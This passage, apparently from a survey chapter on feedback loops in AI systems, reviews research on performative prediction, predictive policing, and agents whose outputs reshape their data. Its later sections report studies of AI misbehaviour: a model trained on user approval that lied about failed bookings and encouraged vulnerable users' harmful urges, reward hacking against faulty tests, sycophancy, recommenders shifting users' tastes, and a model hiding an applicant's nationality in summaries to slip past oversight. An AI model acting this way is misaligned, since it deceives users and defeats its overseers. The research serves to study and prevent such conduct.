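An agent can also test whole plans in a simulation instead of relying on its own understanding of the feedback loops. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on climate policy. The task was to set a global carbon price for each of seven five-year periods up to 2060, using a large simulation of the economy, energy use and the climate. Plans lost points for warming, cost, inequality in emissions and jumps in electricity prices, so scores closer to zero were better.

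CMA-ES, a numerical search method, tested complete price schedules in the simulation and moved towards those that scored well. A language-model agent using gpt-5.6-sol chose one price at a time and saw the results before choosing the next. The search typically scored −0.71 and the agent −1.05. The search found a policy that kept warming within 2°C in all ten repetitions, and the agent did so in six.

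The comparison was unfair because the search had 24 attempts per repetition, the agent had 3, and only the best attempt counted. Even random guessing with 24 attempts scored −0.92, which suggests that much of the gap came from the number of attempts. The score is also a poor guide to good policy. Another controller kept the carbon price at zero and never met the 2°C target, yet its score of −0.85 was also higher than the language-model agent's.

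The simulation also had faults. For one policy, it gave a temperature of −0.66°C in 2060, which changed to 1.96°C after the researchers switched off a faulty checking routine. Zhang and colleagues say it is not yet known how such errors affect the ranking of the methods, so the results don't show that numerical search is better at climate policy.

A search like CMA-ES needs a simulation that can be rerun. It could start again from 2025 two dozen times with a different schedule, whereas an agent acting in the real world gets one attempt. It would also have exploited any fault in the simulation that improved the score. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues delayed the feedback by one five-year step, and the language-model agent's score hardly changed. But the agent had only seven decisions to make, so this is a much milder test of delay than the beer game.

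### Do stronger models still neglect the supply line?

Most of the agents described so far ran on small or older models. Long and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen-3 4B, and Amar used three small models and told them to reason only briefly. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) report the most informative test of stronger models in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. They ran a four-company beer game for 40 days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

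The agents knew how likely each level of demand was and could see their own stock and supply line. Joo and colleagues compared them with two fixed rules. The first is Sterman's formula for human players. The second, called an order-up-to rule, adds the stock to the full supply line, subtracts any backlog, and orders enough to bring the total back to a fixed target. It works like the tank agent that kept track of its orders.

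In some games, the agents also received a warning on day 11 of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 raised the probability to 70% or lowered it to 30%. These probabilities were accurate. Only the importer received supplies through the port. It would lose about 12 units in a closure, so a reasonable response to a 50% chance would be to order about 6 extra.

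| Who places the orders | Cost without a typhoon | Share of the supply line counted | Effect of the warnings on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | 100% | −8 (best version) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 69–90% | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 47–80% | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 52–84% | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 27% at most | +169 |
| Sterman's formula for people | 1,284 | 34% | −6 |

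All four models did better than the formula for people in normal conditions, but they did worse than the order-up-to rule, by 4% to 77%. Three of them took much more of the supply line into account than Sterman's players did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took less of it into account than the players, and at two of the four companies it ordered more when more was already on its way. In normal weather, orders varied less than customer demand at every company, so none of the models produced a bullwhip effect.

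This doesn't mean that stronger models have solved the problem Amar found, because amplifying orders was harder to avoid in her game. Even a textbook ordering rule, which kept revising its forecast of demand, amplified orders by 6 to 41 times in games without a fire. Joo and colleagues' rule had a fixed target and hardly amplified them.

The warnings raised average costs in every chain of language-model agents, although the increase for the two OpenAI models could be due to chance. Three of the four models ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as an ordering rule that covered the expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, even though the port didn't supply them directly. Those orders drew goods away from the importer just before it would need them.

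The weaknesses combined in the chain run by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Orders take four days to arrive, so only those placed by day 12 could get through before the port closed. Sonnet's agents placed most of their extra orders after day 12 and kept ordering more than usual during the closure. When the port closed after a 70% warning, the importer's backlog over the whole game was three times as large as without a warning. The model that counted the smallest share of its supply line lost the most, but with only four models this could be a coincidence. Joo and colleagues propose testing this directly by showing the agents their stock and supply line as a single total.

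All four models ran with little time to reason, and the agents could only reply with a number and a short explanation. They couldn't write and run code, so none of these experiments tested how they would do if they programmed an order-up-to rule and followed it. Models that can build a working factory simulation could surely do this, and it would remove most of their disadvantage in normal conditions.

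A fixed rule has an advantage in a game because its designers know the delays and the pattern of demand. Joo and colleagues found the best targets by testing many on 400 simulated sequences of demand. In a real company, suppliers change and customers behave unexpectedly, and the argument for using a language model is that it can read about such changes and adjust. The typhoon warning was this kind of news, but the language models would have done better on average without it.

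## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

In the ordering experiments, customers bought the same amount whatever the agents expected. But many real forecasts affect the thing they forecast. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that recommends a quiet side road can send so many drivers down it that the road jams. Merton noted that public predictions can change behaviour. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this effect for programs that learn from data. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts.

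The central idea in Perdomo and colleagues' work is the distribution map, which pairs every model an institution could use with the data it would then observe. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data would be the same for every model. When a model becomes less accurate, institutions usually retrain it on the newest data, deploy the new version, and repeat. This creates a feedback loop, and Perdomo and colleagues asked when it settles down. Their basic theory leaves out stocks and delays, so it assumes people respond immediately and fully to the current model.

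### Retraining until nothing changes

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video platform that predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the platform predicts θ minutes, visitors watch for an average of 10 + εθ minutes. The 10 reflects the video's own appeal, and ε is the strength of the platform's influence. To minimize average squared error, the platform sets its new prediction to the latest average watch time whenever it retrains.

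With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20. When the platform predicts 20, visitors watch for 20 minutes on average, so retraining doesn't change the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With ε = 1.2, the next predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. Actual watch times would level off because visitors have limited hours in a day, but the formula doesn't give the level.

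Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters shift. For the loop to settle, people's response has to be weak relative to the curvature of the loss. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. Each retraining leaves at most a fraction ρ = εβ/γ of the distance to the stable model, so in the video example with ε = 0.5, it halves the distance.

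A response in the opposite direction can also be too strong. Suppose a route takes 44 − 1.2θ minutes when an app predicts θ minutes, because a long predicted time puts drivers off. A prediction of 20 would be stable, since the drive would then take 20 minutes. If the app instead predicts 21 and then uses each drive time as its next prediction, the next three predictions are 18.8, 21.4 and 18.3. This is a balancing loop, but its swings grow by 20% each time, much like those of the first tank agent.

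Hardt shows that a platform can measure its own influence from two retrainings. In the first video example, the prediction rose by 10 and then by 5, so ε, the second change divided by the first, is 0.5. The platform can then calculate the stable prediction of 20 without waiting for the loop to settle. This works only if the influence stays the same between rounds.

Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can stabilise a loop with a strong positive influence. With ε = 1.2 and a penalty that halves every prediction, the platform's prediction settles at 12.5 minutes, although visitors then watch for 25. Despite this error, the platform still ranks its videos in the right order if it influences them all equally.

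### Why stable does not mean good

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a second goal, the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data it produces.

Suppose ε is 0.5 again, but promoting a video also attracts a more mixed audience, so that the variance of the viewing time is a constant plus 2θ. Retraining still settles at 20, because the variance doesn't affect the average. The average squared error there is 40 plus the constant. If the platform predicts 16 instead, visitors watch for 18 minutes on average. The miss of 2 minutes adds 4 to the error and the variance adds 32, for a total of 36 plus the constant, which is the lowest any prediction can achieve. The platform therefore minimizes its error by deliberately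 predicting too low, which makes its audience more predictable. An agent that understood its own influence and was rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to do the same.

The two predictions are fairly close in this example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are always close if people respond weakly to the model and the loss isn't too sensitive to the data. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee is often too loose to be useful, and gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst possible one.

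A hypothetical bus company with θ buses and z passengers per bus makes a profit of θz − θ²/2 in some suitable unit. More frequent buses attract more passengers, so z = 0.75θ. But the company assumes z will stay the same as last year, and for a fixed z the most profitable number of buses is z. It starts with 8 buses, gets 6 passengers per bus, and cuts the fleet to 6. That leaves 4.5 passengers per bus, so it cuts again, and the cuts continue until there is no service left.

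The response of 0.75 is below the limit of 1, so the theorem guarantees that the company's planning will converge. But its actual profit with θ buses is θ²/4, which is lowest at zero, and eight buses would have earned 16 every year.

To avoid this, the company has to anticipate how passengers will respond. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map, then choosing the model that would do best if the estimate were correct. The company therefore needs an explicit model of its own influence, which can fail in the same ways as a model of a fishery. It may also fail because people change how they respond once the rule changes, an objection economists call the Lucas critique.

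An optimal model is also harder to recognise than a stable one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, an institution can check whether a model is stable by using it, retraining, and seeing whether the result is the same model. To check whether the model is optimal, the institution would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

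### When no single model is stable

Institutions often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can have a large effect on the outcome. Hospitals, for example, predict which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such predictions self-negating, because a patient with a high predicted risk gets follow-up care that may prevent the readmission.

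In an extreme case, every patient who gets no follow-up care returns to the hospital, and nobody who gets it returns. The hospital gives this care to patients whose predicted risk of returning is at least 50%. If the model predicts 100% for everyone, they all get care and nobody returns. A model retrained on that result predicts 0%, so nobody gets care and everyone returns, and the next model predicts 100% again. Perdomo and colleagues use the same numbers in an abstract example to show that a stable model may not exist.

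Even when a stable model exists, it can be impractical to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once ρ is above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This holds even for squared error and a linear response, and for ρ only slightly above 1 if the answer has to be precise. The video example has a single parameter, so it can be solved by hand. The difficulty comes from models with many parameters that affect one another and have to stay within limits.

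*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both problems by letting the institution choose among several models at random. The paper considers no-regret algorithms, whose average error over time is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Under standard conditions, common methods such as gradient descent qualify, and so does retraining on all past data instead of only the latest. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random choice among all the models such an algorithm has produced is stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average error on the resulting data.

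The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so they can react strongly or abruptly. Versions of the result also cover responses that depend on past models and on several institutions predicting at once. The theorem does require a limit on how large the error can be, and the results for common algorithms also require the model's parameters to stay within a limited range.

If the hospital retrains on all its past records, starting from a prediction of 0%, its next predictions are 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. They eventually alternate between 50%, when everyone gets care, and just under 50%, when nobody does. A random choice among these models is stable, and its average squared error approaches 0.25, the lowest possible, but about half the patients return to hospital. A model that always predicted exactly 50% would have the same error, and no patient would return.

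Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback. Whether it does depends on what counts as running away. In the video example with ε = 1.2, suppose the platform caps its predictions at 100 minutes. Retraining then raises the prediction to 100 and keeps it there, while visitors watch for an average of 130 minutes. The model is stable because no permitted prediction fits the data better, even though its predictions ran away until they reached the cap. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible error, and they leave open when stable and optimal solutions coincide.

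Another drawback of a random mixture is that the institution has to try many models on real people. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a method that needs far fewer trials. To make the mixture ten times closer to stable, the institution adds a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of parameters, whereas with the earlier method it had to multiply the number of trials. Farina and Perdomo also prove that if ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is also stable, so the institution no longer needs to randomise.

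### Patrols that create their own evidence

A prediction can also distort the records of events without changing the events. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and the software then uses the records of those crimes to direct the next patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes this loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to that district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

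If crime is equally common in both districts, patrols settle into a random split, and the balls in the urn at the start determine how likely each split is. With one ball of each colour, a final split of 90 to 10 is as likely as an even one. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues consider the best allocation to be proportional to crime, which would give B 52%.

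A simplified version shows why the small difference grows. Suppose police divide each year's patrols in proportion to the crimes officers found the year before. With equal patrols, B accounts for 52% of the records, so it gets 52% of the patrols the next year. It then accounts for 55% of the records, partly because it has more crime and partly because it has more patrols. B's share reaches 72% after ten years and 92% after 25. Sending every patrol to B is also stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because all new records then come from B and a model that predicts crime only there fits them perfectly.

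Crimes that residents report are less affected, since residents can report them whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues show that including these reports weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. By their formula, B gets 54% of the patrols if reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, and 62% if reports have a weight of a tenth.

One correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. If area A gets 90% of the patrols and area B gets 10%, the police drop 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. A has nine times as many patrols as B, but the police keep 10% of its records and 90% of B's, so the two effects cancel and the remaining records reflect the crime rates. The police can apply this correction to the data without knowing how the software works.

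Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. It got all of them in the urn simulation without the correction, and about the right share with it. They also simulated a year of patrols 300 times with PredPol, a commercial system. Its allocations varied widely between runs. With the correction, they stayed near the right share but were still noisy.

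These tests assumed that officers find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how often they happen. Ensign and colleagues note that reporting rates actually vary by area and type of crime, which might make their correction fail. Their model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the crime rate isn't a fixed number that the police can learn.

### Where decisions feed back

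*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops into five kinds, according to which part of the process a decision changes. Lending can contain all five at once.

| Loop | What the decision changes | In lending | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who seeks a decision | Groups that the bank often rejects stop applying | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
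| Individual | The person | A loan changes someone's real ability to repay | Recommended news changes a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The information about the person | Repaying a loan raises the credit score | Recommendations change a user's viewing history |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank sees repayments only from people it lent to | Police find crimes only where they patrol |
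| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate causes a default | Follow-up care prevents a readmission |

The remedy depends on the kind of loop. A bank with a model loop needs data on people it would normally reject, and could get some by lending to a few of them at random. This wouldn't correct an outcome loop, in which the bank's interest rate causes some of the defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest the bank could instead predict the risk of default separately for each interest rate. In an individual loop, the data may describe people accurately, but earlier decisions have made some of them worse off, so correcting the data doesn't help.

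Sampling loops are easy to miss because the people who leave no longer appear in the data. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one of which was less interested in a certain video on average. Users left if the platform didn't recommend the video to them, and each new user was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. The remaining users were mostly people who liked the video, so surveying them would have made the recommendations look successful.

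Outcome loops can make a harmful model look more accurate than a helpful one. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the readmission model with one that predicts whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. A readmission model that successfully directs care to the patients it flags seems to overestimate their risk, because they don't come back. A hospital that kept whichever model was more accurate in use could therefore keep one that harms patients.

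People may also change their behaviour deliberately to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial loop, though the behaviour isn't always bad. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants study harder and become better qualified, while others only practise for the test. Both groups get higher scores, so the college can't tell them apart by score alone.

### Training on model-generated text

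Language models create a similar loop when developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Rare words and ideas can disappear, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality "model collapse." If a model uses a word once in every 10,000 words on average, and generates 10,000 words to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. A successor trained only on this text would then have no way to learn the word.

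Hardt's analysis leaves out such sampling errors by assuming unlimited data and perfect training. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes, so it keeps its initial errors. Adding real text corrects them. If each round's training data consist of 10% new real text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's difference from real text shrinks by 10% per round and falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

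Progress is much slower if developers keep all the old generated text and add new text in the same proportions. Each new batch of real text is then a smaller share of the collection, so halving the remaining difference eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

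## Will an AI that models its own influence exploit it?

The bus company that cut its service to nothing did harm because it ignored its own influence on passengers. An agent that models its influence can avoid such mistakes, but it can also score well by changing people or data instead of serving people, as when the video platform deliberately predicted too low. Whether it does so depends heavily on how its designers train and select it. They can remove much of the incentive, but every known method involves a trade-off.

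### Hidden incentives

A news service scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning what its readers like, or by making them easier to predict, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines such a shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. These changes can be good, as when a collision warning alters its own data by preventing crashes.

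An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise a program's score, but it can stay hidden, meaning the program learns as if the incentive weren't there. Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to see which training methods reveal hidden incentives.

In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first is exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the uncertainty about the first number in the next round. In the second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. An agent that learns only from the current round should defect.

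Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Population-based training used the same performance measure but often failed when the population was large. In this method, engineers train many copies in parallel and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current results, but copies that had made their own future easier tended to score better when the engineers compared them, so they spread.

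Selection isn't the only cause. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even though it used only the current reward. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates right after cooperating, so it credits the current move with a reward that the previous move earned.

Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the copies among parallel environments, so that one copy's investment benefited another. This brought failures close to the normal level in both tests but didn't work well in a simulated news service. There, population-based training predicted clicks better and shifted readers' interests faster and further.

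### Recommenders that change their users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes lie on a circle, start near 130 degrees, and adapt to what the users expect to see. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving their tastes there.

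The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement with the next item, with one that maximises long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They then retrained both recommenders to score well on all three.

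| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, retrained | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, retrained | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users came to choose items that had no value according to their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users, though less. Retraining the long-run recommender reduced its engagement by 30%.

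A real company can't observe its users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on past choices to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender, which gives designers a model of the loop before they deploy anything. The network overestimated the original long-run recommender's total across the three standards, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. It still ranked that recommender well below the retrained one.

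Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase the recommender's reward, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders cause undesirable shifts.

### Language models that learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a more direct kind of manipulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about urges to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model learned to do so. In another, its attempts to book a ticket failed and users couldn't see the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

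When only 2% of the users in the first setting rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage only them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, which makes the behaviour hard to detect.

Two countermeasures did poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of travelling. Williams and colleagues got similar harmful behaviour from other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in products.

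A language model can also exploit feedback without any further training. Suppose an agent writes posts for a shop and sees how often people share them. If people share angry posts more, each new draft may be angrier than the last, even though nobody asked for anger. In 2024 Pan and colleagues described such loops, in which a model's outputs change the world and the results return as its input. They called the harmful result in-context reward hacking, where "reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want.

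The same ability makes language models useful. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and Wang (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each answer and included all its earlier answers and scores in the next prompt. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the model itself assigned the scores. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly judged another's drafts, and the scores kept rising while the true quality fell.

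Newer models still have this weakness. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws in their instructions in 50% to 70% of writing and coding tasks. This typically fell by more than 90% when a model criticised its first answer and then rewrote the instructions. In *COBALT* (2026), the latest models from early 2026 attempted coding tasks with faulty tests. They could change only their own code, but they still often adapted it to the faulty feedback. Because the feedback in these experiments came from instructions and tests, the results are weaker evidence about an agent whose posts change an audience over months.

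Evidence about people comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that sycophancy is still pervasive in leading models. In the experiments it reviews, people who talked to sycophantic models became more certain and more extreme in their views. They also trusted those models more and considered them less biased. If developers then train on those people's ratings, they reward the model for an error it helped cause.

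### Ignoring some causal paths

One remedy is to stop rewarding an agent for effects it produces by influencing people's minds. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A reader's political beliefs are an example.

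Let Z(a) be how the delicate part develops after action a, and let U be the total reward. An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises U(a, Z(a)). The designer instead picks a harmless default action, d, and has the agent maximise U(a, Z(d)). The agent then gets no reward for any change it makes to the delicate part.

In one illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the new objective, the agent values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it didn't plan.

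The designer needs a model good enough to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone generally can't reveal this when effects take more than one step. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest rougher substitutes, such as assuming that the delicate part doesn't change.

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, three versions of the method all slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it.

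### Rewarding only the present action

Designers can also reward an agent only for its present action. But an agent with such a short horizon could flood the water tank, so someone else has to consider the later effects. In *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer judges how useful each action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of present and future rewards. MONA maximises r + A, where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to control any later state or reward, though the agent can still gain by making its present action look good.

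In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests it hadn't seen.

In another, the model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide each case from its summary. By design, nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with concern. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

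MONA agents can't learn good strategies that their overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake, and it would probably never have learned that move under MONA. MONA also doesn't help when the harm takes only one action. It wouldn't have stopped the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment from encouraging drug use, because the model did so in a single reply.

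The overseer's approval also mustn't depend on results. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based it on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that the method's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In a system with long delays, the agent's foresight is therefore only as good as the overseer's, and an overseer who forgets about orders that haven't arrived yet will approve too many new ones.

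### Answers that nobody reads

Some AI systems only answer questions, so they influence the world only through their answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. An automated process occasionally hides an answer at random, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. People read all the other answers, which earn no reward. The oracle therefore can't gain by influencing its readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

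One experiment used 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a preset profit if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of the preset profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a preset profit of 6, a trained oracle forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 when people saw the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the oracle had no incentive to find it.

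The oracle is thus accurate about what happens when nobody reads its answer, but people usually do read it. It also learns slowly, because it trains only on the hidden answers. If the system hides one answer in 100, the oracle needs 10,000 questions to get 100 training examples. Someone must also be able to check the hidden answers. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors would have to try it without having read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the oracle's planning model, so users still see every answer.

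### Scoring forecasts that influence outcomes

Users often want to know what will happen after they read the forecast. The usual way to reward honesty is a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters expect the highest score if they report what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most research on these rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes.

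Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability p scores 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if it happens and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it doesn't. Suppose publicity from the forecast affects whether a concert sells out, so that the chance is 60% plus a quarter of the forecast. A forecast of 80% is honest, because the chance is then 80%, and its expected score is 0.68. A forecast of 95% raises the chance only to about 84%, but its expected score is 0.70. The forecaster gains by exaggerating because a more certain event is easier to predict.

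*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under mild conditions the highest-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one. With two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can bring that forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes, but the penalties for misstatement become very uneven. Suppose the true probability can move by half as much as the forecast does, and the designer wants errors below 0.01. The paper's rule then penalizes a small misstatement about 360 times as heavily near a probability of two-thirds as near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

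If the forecaster is trained on each outcome as if its forecast hadn't influenced it, as in the repeated retraining of the previous section, any forecast it settles on is honest, but the result may still be bad. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of a bank run matches the forecast at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining from a first forecast of 55% leads to 10%, while starting from 65% leads to 90%. The quadratic rule gives both final forecasts the same expected score, 0.82, although the 10% forecast leaves the bank fairly safe and the 90% forecast probably ruins it.

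Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take, but a forecaster can then steer the choice. Suppose supplier A delivers on time 50% of the time and supplier B 25%. If the forecaster claims that A's rate is only 20%, the manager chooses B, whose lateness is easier to predict. This raises the forecaster's expected score from −0.69 to −0.56 under a common logarithmic scoring rule.

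*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by using two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the other's. An action whose outcome is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the manager towards it. Hudson proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can do this while the manager always takes the best action. The proof assumes both forecasters know the same true probabilities, and it guarantees accuracy only for the action the manager chooses.

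### Does an agent without the incentive still prevent harm?

An agent with no incentive to act through a feedback loop also has no incentive to prevent harm through it. A news service trained to ignore its effect on readers' views has no reason to stop if it is radicalising them. The ice-cream agent has no reason to help the person who fell into the river. Influence is also often a system's whole purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when we ask an AI about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

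Designers could reward the agent for preventing the harm, but that would give it an incentive to control people in another way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender trained only to match users' starting tastes would try to stop those tastes from changing. Krueger and colleagues often prefer an agent with no incentive either way, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

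An agent can model a feedback loop without being rewarded through it. A counterfactual oracle can forecast that a bank will fail if nobody acts. If a regulator reads the forecast and tries to rescue the bank, the oracle gets no reward whether or not the rescue works. Only the regulator then has a motive to prevent harm, and the regulator needs enough time and authority to act. A pricing agent that changes its prices every few seconds leaves no time for anyone to read a forecast, so its designers would have to set limits in advance.

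This separation also requires that nothing else rewards the influence. A company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one that earns the most clicks over a year is running a slow version of population-based training, even if each recommender is short-sighted. Hudson adds that economic competition could select for manipulative forecasters, and that a model trained only on historical data might start to manipulate outcomes once it can influence them.

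Designers must also separate the influence they want from the influence they don't. This is easy for the tank agent, which must control the water level but doesn't need to influence the person who reads the gauge. It is harder for a trading agent, because any large trade moves the asset's market price. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt count that price as delicate where deliberately moving it would be illegal manipulation.

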